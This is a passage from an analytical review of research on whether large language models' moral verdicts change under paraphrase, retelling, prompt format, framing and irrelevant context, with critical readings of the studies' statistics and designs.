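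The flips clustered in certain posts. Each post went through twelve surface tests (three edits on each of four models), and 59% of the posts had no flips. If flips had occurred at random, only about 39% would have had none.

An earlier study of paraphrase, *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), measured how similar the principles behind a model's answers were, rather than whether its judgments flipped. The researchers had the open model Vicuna-13b write five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions, and filtered them with an automatic score for similar meaning and different wording. They put the paraphrases to 11 models, from the tiny OPT-125m to GPT-4. A language model then reduced each answer to a "rule of thumb", a short principle such as a duty to tell the truth. The researchers turned these rules into vectors and used them to calculate a consistency score, which is higher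 when the rules behind the five answers are more alike. No model scored above 0.681, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did better than GPT-4.

This score doesn't translate into a flip rate. If a model told the nurse in all five answers to report the error, but cited honesty in some and patient safety in others, it would lose points for inconsistent rules even though its verdict never changed. Bonagiri and colleagues established that the models of 2023 justified themselves differently when someone reworded a question, which is a weaker finding than that they judged differently.

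Tests on 2026 models suggest that a plain paraphrase rarely changes a verdict. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on ten pairs of paraphrased scenarios, with reasoning on and off. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten pairs in both settings. But with so few pairs, the 95% confidence intervals extend about 20 points either way.

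*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a larger test, which asks models what they would protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. Gemini 3.8 Flash paraphrased 285 prompts, and two other models checked that the rewrites kept the same meaning and constraints and read as natural English. On the 262 prompts that passed, four models showed no statistically reliable change in how often they put the living creature first. This is a net figure, so reversals in opposite directions would cancel out. The strict filter also limits the result to careful paraphrases, and a worried person retelling a story will be less careful.

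Translation is a more drastic rewording. Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, put four dilemmas to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B in seven languages, with the answers in every possible order. GPT-4 resolved one of the four dilemmas one way in English and the opposite way in most of the other languages. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, translated English test cases into five languages. A later revision of the paper covers 13 open models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. Verdicts on the same case differed from the English ones 18% of the time in Spanish, 20% in Russian and 21% in Chinese. In one case, someone stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer was taking a break from overwork. The model called this excuse unreasonable in Arabic but accepted it in English,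 Chinese, Russian and Spanish. The researchers found that translations of a case stayed close to one another in meaning, but they used an automatic measure that could easily miss a shift in moral tone. Poor command of a language probably explains part of the variation. On dilemmas that native speakers had written and judged, Farid and colleagues report an average accuracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.75 in English and 0.32 in Hindi. A score of 0.32 on a choice between two actions suggests failure at the task more than a different moral outlook.

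### What the change of narrator changed

Retelling the story had a much larger effect than any surface edit. The third-person version flipped 27.3% of verdicts and the first-person version flipped 21.3%. The first-person figure is odd because forum posts are already in the first person. That edit kept the narrator and removed the references to Reddit, changing "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" to "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" It's hard to see why this flipped more than a fifth of verdicts when deleting a whole sentence flipped only 8%.

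The answer options are a likely explanation. According to the templates in the paper's appendix, a model judging an original post chose among the forum's own abbreviations, such as "YTA" ("You're the Asshole") and "NTA" ("Not the Asshole"). For a first-person retelling it chose among labels such as "At_Fault" and "Not_At_Fault", and for a third-person one among labels such as "Main_At_Fault" and "Others_At_Fault". The methods section mentions both prompts tailored to each format and identical instructions, so it is unclear which the models received. If they did receive the tailored prompts, the 24.3% combines the effects of a new telling, a new question and new labels. The Moral Machine dispute showed that new labels alone can have a large effect on judgments, at least in small models.

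Forum vocabulary such as "AITA" may also make models more likely to side with the narrator, because the forum's members usually do and the models may have learned from many of its threads. Under the original prompt, the four models blamed only the other party in 55.6% of their verdicts. After the retellings, verdicts that blamed one person became rarer, and "everyone at fault" and "no one at fault" became more common. The experiment cannot confirm that the forum's vocabulary is the reason.

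Comparing the first-person and third-person retellings would better isolate the narrator's effect, because neither contains jargon. The six-point gap between their flip rates is only a rough guide, since the two versions may have changed the verdicts on different posts. The retellings would also differ in more than grammar, because Gemini was instructed to describe events "neutrally" and to call the narrator "the main person". In one post, a former boyfriend gave the narrator a gaming chair "cuz I needed one". In the third-person version, which drops the slang, "their partner gave the main person an old gaming chair". *Principled Under Pressure* controlled such differences more tightly.

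A change of verdict may also be justified here, since people who tell their own story leave things out. A neutral third-person account reads as if an independent witness wrote it, so there is less reason to suspect that something is missing. The 24.3% is therefore good evidence that a verdict on a forum post may change when the post is rewritten in formal prose and the set of answers is different, but weak evidence about the effect of the narrator alone.

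Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also counted words of confidence ("clearly", "definitely") and of doubt ("perhaps", "seems") in the explanations. After the third-person retelling, the language shifted towards confidence by 0.082 words per 100, or about one word in every 1,200. They describe this shift as substantial, but few readers would notice it in a one-paragraph explanation.

### When a narrator's self-defence backfires

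In one post, the narrator's girlfriend of three years, who gets severe anxiety from caffeine, asks for a cup of Earl Grey. The narrator asks whether she is sure and tries to nudge her to reconsider. She is hurt, and says she now feels unable to talk about her anxiety if it comes on later. The narrator ends by asking whether it was wrong to question her decision.

Three of the four models found no one at fault, and the other blamed the girlfriend. Gemini then replaced the closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", leaving the events unchanged. Three of the four models now put the narrator at fault, although the edit was supposed to help the narrator and a model that tends to agree with users should have agreed. Claude called the behaviour "paternalistic", and Qwen called it "judgmental and unsupportive". Across all the variants, this post produced 26 flips, and 24 of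 them moved the narrator from blameless to sharing or bearing the blame.

The effect across the whole collection was much weaker. Assertions of innocence flipped 11% of verdicts and raised the share that put the narrator alone at fault by 1.9 percentage points. A remark that other people thought the narrator was wrong raised that share by 4.3 points, the largest shift from any of the six cues. The two other cues meant to help the narrator were remarks that friends approved and that the other person always behaved like this. Across all three cues meant to help, 1,404 verdicts flipped from blameless to guilty and 938 flipped from guilty to blameless.

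Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. Two features of the experiment make this less certain. Most narrators were blameless to begin with, so verdicts had more room to move against them than in their favour. Gemini was also told to remove any sentence that contradicted the added defence, so it deleted the narrator's doubts along with the question. In another post it cut "I felt bad for blowing up" and inserted a claim that the reaction was justified. Remorse is relevant to how people judge one another, so a model that became harsher may have been responding to the missing apology. Adding the defence to posts without doubts or apologies would separate these explanations.

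The result is evidence that these models don't simply agree with whatever the narrator claims, although the reported opinions of others did affect their judgments somewhat.

### Which verdicts flip

The tea case was a close call from the start, and much of the instability comes from close calls. When the story changed, verdicts of "no one at fault" flipped in 54.0% of cases and "everyone at fault" in 50.6%, compared with 29.8% for "narrator at fault" and 8.9% for "other party at fault".

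The ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages, which don't fit the overall flip rate of 12.4%. Since 55.6% of the original verdicts blamed the other party, the overall rate would be about 18% even if all the remaining verdicts flipped at only 29.8%. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The ranking is plausible because a verdict that divides the blame equally can shift towards either person.

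Many flips do not change whether the narrator is to blame. A change from "narrator at fault" to "everyone at fault", for example, still blames the narrator. Across all models, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator was at fault, which amounts to about one in fourteen of all judgments. For GPT-4.1 the share of flips was only 28%, so it is steadier on this question than its flip rate suggests. For Qwen, which seldom used the two verdicts that divide the blame, the share was 78%.

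Switching models changed the verdict more often than any of the eleven edits to the story did. On identical posts, pairs of the four models disagreed 29% of the time on average. Among the posts where at least one model flipped its verdict, agreement between models rose by 1.8 points after the edits, so some flips brought an outlier back to the majority view.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested whether variation between repeated runs predicts which verdicts will flip. They collected 15 verdicts on each of 200 original posts, calculated the normalized entropy from 14 of them, and compared the remaining one with the verdicts on the altered versions. Without this separation, a single stray verdict could raise both the entropy and the number of flips, creating a spurious correlation. Entropy did predict flips, with correlations from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek. In the fitted curves, a post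 with an entropy of 0.05 had a flip rate of 15% to 25%, and one with an entropy of 0.4 had a flip rate of 35% to 55%.

However, much of this relation comes from noise. With five possible verdicts, an entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of 9 to 5 among the 14 runs. Two runs of the same unaltered post would disagree with probability 2 × (9/14) × (5/14) = 0.46, so the flip rate at that entropy is about what it would be if the edits had no effect. At an entropy of 0.05, two identical runs would disagree only about 3% of the time, so the edits must cause most of the 15% to 25% flip rate.

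Repeated runs therefore help find the cases on which a model has no settled verdict, but they are weak evidence that its other verdicts would hold under rewording. A model may condemn the nurse in all 15 runs and still acquit her when she words her story differently.

### Changing the instructions and the form of the answer

The protocol experiment produced some of the highest flip rates in the study, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that protocol matters more than any change to the story, but their sampling weakens this comparison. They measured the protocol rates in the table above on 100 unaltered posts, 25 for each of the four verdicts that assign or deny fault, as judged by one run of GPT-4.1. About three quarters of the sample therefore carried one of the fragile verdicts, compared with fewer than half in the full collection. Any change, or even a rerun of the same prompt, would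 flip more verdicts in such a sample. The rates are also imprecise because each model judged only 100 posts. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.1's 39% runs from about 29% to 49%.

Within the sample, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. This may be because a model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. When the verdict comes first, the explanation has to fit it, but when the explanation comes first, it has usually mentioned both sides before the model gives a verdict. The share of verdicts that blamed one person alone fell from 71.0% to 67.2% when the explanation came first, which is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it.

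Moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts and had the opposite tendency, with 78.8% of verdicts blaming one person alone. GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts and Claude only 11%, which may not be far above noise in a sample this fragile. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the instructions as identical in both places, but in the templates they print, the system version shortens the definitions of the labels. For example, the usual prompt explains "no one at fault" in four sentences, including "Nobody needs to be held accountable", while the system version has a single line. The new wording may explain the flips as much as the new position does. Either way, an edit that looks routine can change verdicts, so developers need to test it on the model they are using.

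Free-form advice differed most from the usual protocol, at 55.0%. Without instructions to judge, the models mostly offered sympathy and practical suggestions. The share of replies that put the narrator alone at fault fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% of the replies counted as giving no verdict. A person who tells their story in a chat window will therefore probably get a milder response than one would expect from a test with fixed answers.

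The 55.0% figure is less reliable than the others because it depends on another model's labelling of the replies. That model was GPT-4.1-mini according to the methods section, although two of the paper's tables mention Gemini. In a check on a sample with many ambiguous replies, two people chose the same label out of five for 66% of the replies. Their kappa was 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4.1-mini's labels matched one person's on 48% of the replies and the other's on 56%. It labelled 40% of the replies "no verdict", while the two people did so for 15% to 19%. Some of the 55.0% must therefore be labelling errors.

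The labels are much more reliable on the simpler question of whether the reply holds the narrator responsible. The two people agreed on this 89% of the time, and GPT-4.1-mini agreed with them about as often. Across all 1,200 texts in the protocol experiment, which included edited posts, free-form advice cleared 775 narrators whom the usual protocol had blamed and blamed 100 whom the protocol had cleared. Labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large imbalance, but it does not show which response was better. Models may condemn people too readily when they have to choose a label, and may be too polite to criticize them when giving free-form advice.

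### Whether reasoning makes verdicts steadier

Models that work through a dilemma before answering might depend less on the format of the question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the 1,200 texts to o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The flip rate was 19.4% overall and ranged from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B.

Two of these models have close counterparts without reasoning, which allows a fairer comparison. Claude gave the same verdict under all three structured protocols (verdict first, explanation first, and instructions in the system prompt) on 67.8% of the texts without extended thinking and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek V3 did so on 58.6%, and R1, its reasoning version, on 61.3%. These gains are very small compared with the gap between GPT-4.1 (58.9%) and o3-mini (78.4%), but those two models differ in too many ways for us to attribute the gap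 to reasoning.

Three of the reasoning models reveal a trace, the text they write while working towards an answer. The researchers collected 9,831 traces and had Gemini 2.5 Flash label them, after checking its labels against those of two people on about 100 traces. In 58% of the traces, the model took a side in the first third of its analysis, before it had weighed both parties' positions. In 28%, it tested its conclusion in a way that could plausibly have changed it, for example by building the best case for the person it was about to blame. Claude did this in half of its traces and QwQ-32B in 14%. QwQ-32B often wrote "but wait" and reconsidered the alternatives without settling on a view, and it was the least stable of the four models.

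On dilemmas where a model checked its reasoning under all three protocols, its verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% where it never did. This doesn't mean that checking does harm, since hard dilemmas probably lead to both checking and inconsistent verdicts.

The researchers support that reading by reporting that the models tended to check themselves on the same dilemmas. When one model did so, the others did too 85.2% of the time. But the paper gives two figures for the overall rate of checking, 45.8% in the text and 85.6% in a table. If the second is right, an overlap of 85.2% is about what chance would produce, and there is no evidence that the models tended to check themselves on the same dilemmas.

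These reasoning models are all from early 2025, and later ones may behave differently. In Huang's experiment, more reasoning nearly removed the effect of answer position in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newer evidence on paraphrases is too limited to show any benefit from reasoning. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each gave matching judgments on all ten pairs of paraphrases without reasoning and on nine with it.

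## Testing how the same choice is framed

A framing effect is a change of verdict caused by describing or stressing the same choice differently. Unlike a careful paraphrase, framing deliberately changes the emphasis of a case. Researchers use the word both for rewording the same facts and for adding details. As an example of rewording, the nurse could tell a model that 90% of error reports lead to no penalty, or that 10% lead to one. Both sentences describe the same outcomes, so neither gives a reason for a different verdict. She could also add that her colleague is in tears, or that the colleague is her sister. Neither detail changes what happened to the patient, but many people would treat the family tie, and perhaps the tears, as a reason for leniency.

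### Lives saved and lives lost

The classic test of equivalent descriptions is the disease problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and would otherwise save nobody. Another group read that 400 people would die for certain under the first programme, while under the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and otherwise all 600 would. The options are the same in both versions, and each saves 200 people on average. Yet 72% of the first group chose the sure option, compared with 22% of the second. Their explanation was that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and tend to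 avoid risk when choosing between gains and seek it when choosing between losses.

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models four problems of this form in November 2026. The problems concerned a disease outbreak, a reserve fund of $600,000, municipal equipment in the path of a storm, and a forest threatened by wildfire. In each, the sure option saved one third of what was at risk, and the gamble saved either all of it or none. Each problem had one version worded in gains and one worded in losses. Each model answered each version 30 times at temperature 1, with the two options in random order.

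In some runs the models answered immediately. In others they could first open up to two, three or four of seven information cards about the options, on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. The gap in the table is the share of sure choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, in percentage points.

| Model | Sure option, gain wording, no cards | Sure option, loss wording, no cards | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
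|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, all six models shifted in the same direction as people, by 27 to 79 points. Four of them switched their usual choice from the sure option to the gamble. The exact size of a gap means little, because it also depended on the wording. Across the original wording and two paraphrases, the no-card gap varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

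With two cards the gap was smaller in every model, but reading more cards did not always shrink it further. Qwen3's gap rose from 2 points with two cards to 10 with four, and GPT-4o-mini ended with a larger gap than it had without any cards. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided in advance that a gap under 10 points would matter little in practice. Only 2 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit were reliably below 10 points.

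The cards are also weak evidence that information reduces framing effects. The prompts without cards had a different format, which may explain part of the drop. Most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble, such as a delay of two weeks or unknown side effects. The models already chose the sure option almost every time under gain wording, so making the gamble less attractive would narrow the gap even if the models remained just as sensitive to wording.

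One objection to the test is that the two wordings are not quite equivalent. "200 people are saved for certain" does not mention the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean at least 200, which would make the sure option better than the gamble. "400 people will die for certain" can't be read that way. Chandramouli and Gernand suggest that the two outbreak versions may not read as exact complements, and some of their results fit this explanation. Once GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had opened cards, almost all of their remaining gap came from the outbreak described in deaths, where they chose the sure option in 73% and 66% of runs, compared with at least 96% in every other scenario. Another possible explanation is that the disease problem is famous and may have appeared in both models' training data.

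The objection doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's behaviour. When it could open three or four cards, it opened the worst-case card in at least 90% of runs. For the outbreak, that card describes the sure option as "400 people are not saved", whichever version the model read, and the other scenarios have similar cards. GPT-4o-mini therefore nearly always saw the full figures, but its gap was still 59 and 66 points.

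Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students. When students had opened no card or one card, they chose the sure option in 69% of the gain-worded decisions and 49% of the loss-worded ones, a difference of 19 points. After they had opened more cards, there was no clear difference. These results don't establish that the models, with differences of 27 to 79 points, are more easily swayed than students, and the researchers decline to compare the sizes. The students always saw the outbreak and the fund as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire as losses, so the topic and the order changed along with the wording. They also chose how many cards to open, and opened fewer in the later scenarios, perhaps because they were tired.

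All six models answered without reasoning first. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on risky choices. According to Chandramouli and Gernand, it found that conversational models were sensitive to the frame and reasoning models were not. The gaps in the table may therefore not carry over to a model that reasons before it chooses.

### Chances of failure, and acts a person should not do

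Reasoning models may be more susceptible to framing when they give advice. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 situations in which someone considers a risky step, such as a medical treatment, an investment or a consumer claim. One version of each situation gave the odds as a chance of success and the other gave the matching chance of failure. Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain. The answer changed between versions in 32.4% of pairs. The rate was 63% for GPT-4o-mini and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, changed their answers in about a third of pairs.

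Random variation explains little of this. In a smaller check on three models, two runs disagreed 7.1% of the time with the same framing and 34.3% of the time with opposite framings. But only 42 of 6,644 pairs moved between yes and no, and the other 2,111 changes were into or out of "uncertain". The most common change, in 1,301 pairs, was from "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success to "no" when it gave the chance of failure. A study that allowed only yes or no would have forced these uncertain answers to one side, and could have reported far more reversals or far fewer.

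Loss wording made the models in the disease-type problems gamble more, but it made the models in this study more cautious. A likely reason is that "400 people will die for certain" makes the sure option look bad, while "a 40% chance of failure" makes the risky step look bad. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, predicting a framing effect requires knowing which option the wording makes less attractive.

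In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models moral dilemmas and asked whether they agreed that someone "should" or "should not" do something. For example, one wording said that a hospital should override a patient's refusal of treatment, and the other said that it should not. The models included three from the GPT-5 series and two from the Claude 4.5 series. Each model answered 14 dilemmas, 30 times per wording. Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "should not" as support for the act.

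By that count, four small open models supported the act in 24% of answers under "should" and 77% under "should not". That means they agreed with 24% of the proposals to act and 23% of the proposals not to act. A model that ignored the word "not", or that disagreed with most statements regardless of content, would produce the same averages. This looks more like a failure to process the question correctly than a moral view that changes with the wording. The commercial models were mostly more consistent, but agreement between models still fell from 73% under "should" to 59% under "should not".

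The two statements are not strict opposites, because someone who thinks an act permissible but not required can reject both. Elkins and Chun acknowledge this but found such a view in only 1 of 198 answers they coded by hand. Their coding also showed a more serious problem, which is that forcing each answer into "agree" or "disagree" overstated real endorsement by 38% because it turned hedges and abstentions into verdicts. The instability is therefore real but smaller than the raw percentages suggest. Reasoning reduced the effect of wording, as it did in the risky choices. Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive to wording with reasoning than without it.

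### Stressing consequences, suffering or closeness

Sauter and Schirmer chose features of a case that are known to influence people, whereas none of the edits above was meant to give the model a new reason. Their dataset, Contextual MoralChoice, starts from the high-ambiguity scenarios of MoralChoice in which exactly one of the two actions breaks a moral rule. GPT-4o wrote up to three variations of each scenario, and after a manual review the dataset had 302 base scenarios. It has 269 variations that spell out the consequences of breaking the rule, 138 that describe the suffering that breaking it would relieve, and 178 that replace a stranger with someone close.

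In one scenario the choice is between killing a gang leader and refusing to kill him:

| Version | What the prompt describes |
|---|---|
| Base | A gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader |
| Consequences | The same, with the remark that the killing could prevent "innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang" |
| Suffering | The same, with the hostages' "terrified screams and desperate pleas for help" on a recording |
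| Closeness | The hostages are "your family" |

The measure of change is the contextual preference shift. For a scenario x, a variation v and the rule-breaking action a:

contextual preference shift = p(a | v(x)) − p(a | x)

Each p is a marginal action likelihood, which keeps simple order effects out of the comparison. Suppose a model chooses to kill the leader in 12 of its 60 answers to the base scenario and in 21 of 60 when the hostages are family. The shift is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule.

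A single user would hardly notice a shift of that size. If the user asked each version once, the two answers would differ with probability 0.20 × 0.65 + 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.41, but two answers to the same version differ with an average probability of 0.39. A 15-point shift matters most in a system that judges many cases, which would break the rule in 15 more cases out of every hundred.

Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, from one with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the base scenarios, 19 usually kept to the rule. The variations moved nearly all the models towards breaking it, mostly by 5 to 15 points. On average across the models, consequences had the largest effect, followed by suffering and then closeness, though the order was different for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that were strict in the base scenarios shifted about as much as lenient ones, so being strict by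 default doesn't mean a model will keep its verdict when someone adds context.

The effect of closeness on verdicts also depended on the rule at stake. It averaged 16 points in dilemmas about depriving someone of pleasure, but only 4 points in dilemmas about killing.

Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models were more sensitive. GPT-5.1 shifted by 5.3 points for consequences, 3.7 for suffering and 4.7 for closeness. As a group, however, proprietary models shifted less than open models only for consequences (9.1 points against 11.1). They shifted slightly more for suffering (7.7 against 5.8) and closeness (6.3 against 4.8).

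Averages of this size can hide complete reversals. One dilemma is whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When the prompt spelled out the harm a ban would prevent, some models went from never breaking the rule to always breaking it. Mentioning "sleepless nights and anxiety" had the same effect on some GPT-4 and Claude models.

### How people reacted to the same variations

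For comparison, Sauter and Schirmer gave 20 of the scenarios to 132 people, each of whom saw one version of every scenario. People also moved towards breaking the rule, but closeness moved them most (12.2 points), then suffering (10.5), then consequences (8.3), the reverse of the models' average order. The ranking among people is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (5 to 19 points for closeness, 4 to 13 for consequences). The instructions may also have affected the ranking, because Sauter and Schirmer told people to follow their first intuition, which they note probably favours family ties and visible suffering over a calculation of results. The sample was largely young and European.

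The researchers then checked whether the scenarios that shifted people's judgments most also shifted the models' judgments most. For most models the correlations were weak, and for GPT-5.1 they were between 0.03 and 0.11. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model can agree with people on the base case and still react to different features of it.

The survey is too small to show this well, though it may be true. Only about 33 people saw each version of a scenario. The difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of about 12 points, which is as large as the average shift. Chance could therefore account for about half of the variation between scenarios in the human data, and even a model that reacted exactly as people do would correlate only moderately with it.

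In some scenarios, framing affected people and models differently. When a scenario included an explicit command, such as an order for soldiers to stand down while civilians were in danger, all three variations strongly changed people's judgments but barely changed the models'. Vivid descriptions of a dying patient's agony made people more willing to assist a death, but most models' judgments did not change. In some cases where a family tie conflicted with a professional duty, the variations often led models to abandon the duty, while people held to it.

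### Which shifts count against a model

If a model changes its answer when the wording changes from "saved" to "die", that is a fault on any moral view, provided that both versions make clear what happens to everyone, because both then contain the same reasons. The same is true when a chance of success is reworded as the matching chance of failure. The experiments on gains and losses are therefore evidence of inconsistency, although most of their scenarios are about risk and money, and only the outbreak scenario closely resembles a moral dilemma. The "should not" experiment is evidence of inconsistency in moral dilemmas as well, once hedged answers are excluded.

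The results from Contextual MoralChoice do not support that charge by themselves, because its variations can supply moral reasons to choose differently. Closeness is the clearest example. Replacing strangers with "your family" changes who is in danger, and on many moral views people owe more to their families than to strangers and may sometimes break a rule for them. Impartial theories reject this, and people in official roles are usually expected to set family ties aside. So a 10-point shift could be reasonable in a model advising a parent but unacceptable in one that ranks patients for a hospital. Sauter and Schirmer also treat how sensitive a model should be as an open question, and in a separate experiment they adjusted the sensitivity of one small model.

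The consequences variation was supposed to make explicit what the scenario already implied, but some of its text adds new information. The base version of the kidnapping mentions no future crimes, so a model that gives weight to "further crimes by the gang" is responding to a new fact. The suffering variation comes closest to pure emphasis, since any reader could infer that hostages are terrified. A model that changes its verdict when the text mentions their screams may be giving too much weight to vivid description, but it could also be inferring how badly the hostages are being treated.

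Two further results bear on whether the models were weighing reasons. First, switching on reasoning changed GPT-5.1's shifts by at most 1.4 points. Reasoning appears to remove the gain-loss effect in risky choices, so shifts that remain with reasoning on may be a different kind of response. However, this evidence comes from very few models, and Qwen3-8B's reaction to consequences did fall with reasoning on, from 17.5 points to 11.6. Second, models in some cases let a family tie override a professional duty, which suggests instead that they were reacting to the mention of family whether or not it was relevant.

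Every variation favours breaking the rule, so the design cannot distinguish a model that weighed each reason from one that became more lenient after any remark in favour of breaking it. Both would show positive shifts. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they have no control with morally irrelevant additions. Such a control would help, as would variations that favour keeping the rule, for example that the gang leader has agreed to negotiate. A model that weighs reasons should become more lenient after reasons to break the rule, stricter after reasons to keep it, and hardly change after irrelevant remarks.

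Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, did include a control, measuring how often plain paraphrases changed a model's decision. They rewrote about 24,000 cases from existing collections of moral dilemmas, medical triage decisions, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations in three ways. One rewrite told the story in terms of a particular value, another placed the consequences of the options sooner or later, and the third described an option more vividly. The table shows how often decisions changed, as a range across three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

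| Rewrite | Moral dilemmas: rewritten | Moral dilemmas: paraphrased | Supreme Court cases: rewritten | Supreme Court cases: paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses a value | 33–43% | 12–14% | 40–49% | 19–25% |
| Changes the time horizon | 10–26% | 13–16% | 23–27% | 18–21% |
| Adds vividness | 10–13% | 9–13% | 8–10% | 8–15% |

Stressing a value flipped far more decisions than paraphrasing did. Vivid wording had almost no more effect than paraphrasing, which suggests that concrete language alone does little to change these models' decisions. Hwang and colleagues report that the patterns also held in larger and proprietary models.

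The high rates for values are closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would see, because the researchers first recorded which option a model preferred and then wrote the new version to favour the other one. A user who described a case without knowing the model's preference would push against it only some of the time.

Some of the rewrites used by Hwang and colleagues may change the facts of a case, although they describe the rewrites as preserving the facts and an automatic check rated them highly on this point. In one example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate". The new wording leaves open whether the post does harm, so a careful moderator might remove the first post and keep the second. Changing the time horizon raises a similar problem in medical triage, where Llama 3.1 8B changed 79% of its decisions, compared with 42% after a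 paraphrase. If the new wording implies that one patient will benefit this week and another only in several months, it adds information that a triage nurse would also want to consider.

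## Testing irrelevant context in moral and policy decisions

A distractor is text or an image added to a prompt that has no bearing on the moral question. For example, the nurse might mention that a drunk man bothered her on the way to work before describing the vitamin tablet, or the hospital's software might send the model a version number along with the reporting policy. Neither addition is a reason for or against keeping quiet, so it would be hard to defend a change in the model's verdict because of one.

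Three studies from 2026 tested additions like these, and their results seem to conflict. Some small models changed their answers to open moral questions a great deal. Eight models that applied written rules to loans, grades and patients hardly changed theirs. Models that judged the safety of other AI systems fell in between.

### Pleasant, neutral and unpleasant stories

Some psychologists argue that incidental circumstances sway people's moral behaviour. For example, they say shoppers help strangers more when they smell cinnamon rolls and less when a lawnmower is running nearby. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for similar effects in language models. They assembled 30 short stories and 30 images, each set split evenly into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant items. The stories came from a psychological database in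 which readers had rated how pleasant each text was. The researchers left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from ordinary duties, and rewrote the stories in the second person. In one pleasant story, you eat breakfast in your slippers on a Saturday. In a neutral one, you untangle your hair after a party. In an unpleasant one, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station.

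Each story preceded a question from one of three datasets, with the word "Later" between them. The first was MoralChoice, where the model chose between two actions. The second was a sample of 500 everyday actions from Norm Bank, a large collection of moral judgments by ordinary people, and the model had to call each action good, acceptable or wrong. The third was 250 posts from the Reddit forum described earlier. For Norm Bank and the forum posts, the story was in the system prompt. The models were GPT-4.1 and three small models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B.

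For MoralChoice, the researchers kept the scenarios in which one action follows a moral rule and the other breaks it. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model and calculated a score:

score = p(follows the rule) / (p(follows the rule) + p(breaks the rule))

If a model gives the rule-following action a probability of 0.6 and the other action 0.2, with the rest on invalid answers, the score is 0.75. The researchers averaged the scores over both answer orders. The table shows the average scores for each kind of story.

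| Scenarios | Model | No added text | Pleasant | Neutral | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| | Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| High ambiguity | Llama 3.2 3B | 56.1% | 52.3% | 52.3% | 51.2% |
| | Qwen3 4B | 63.9% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 61.4% |
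| | Gemma 3 4B | 63.8% | 65.9% | 65.3% | 62.9% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 70.9% | 71.8% | 71.7% | 70.0% |

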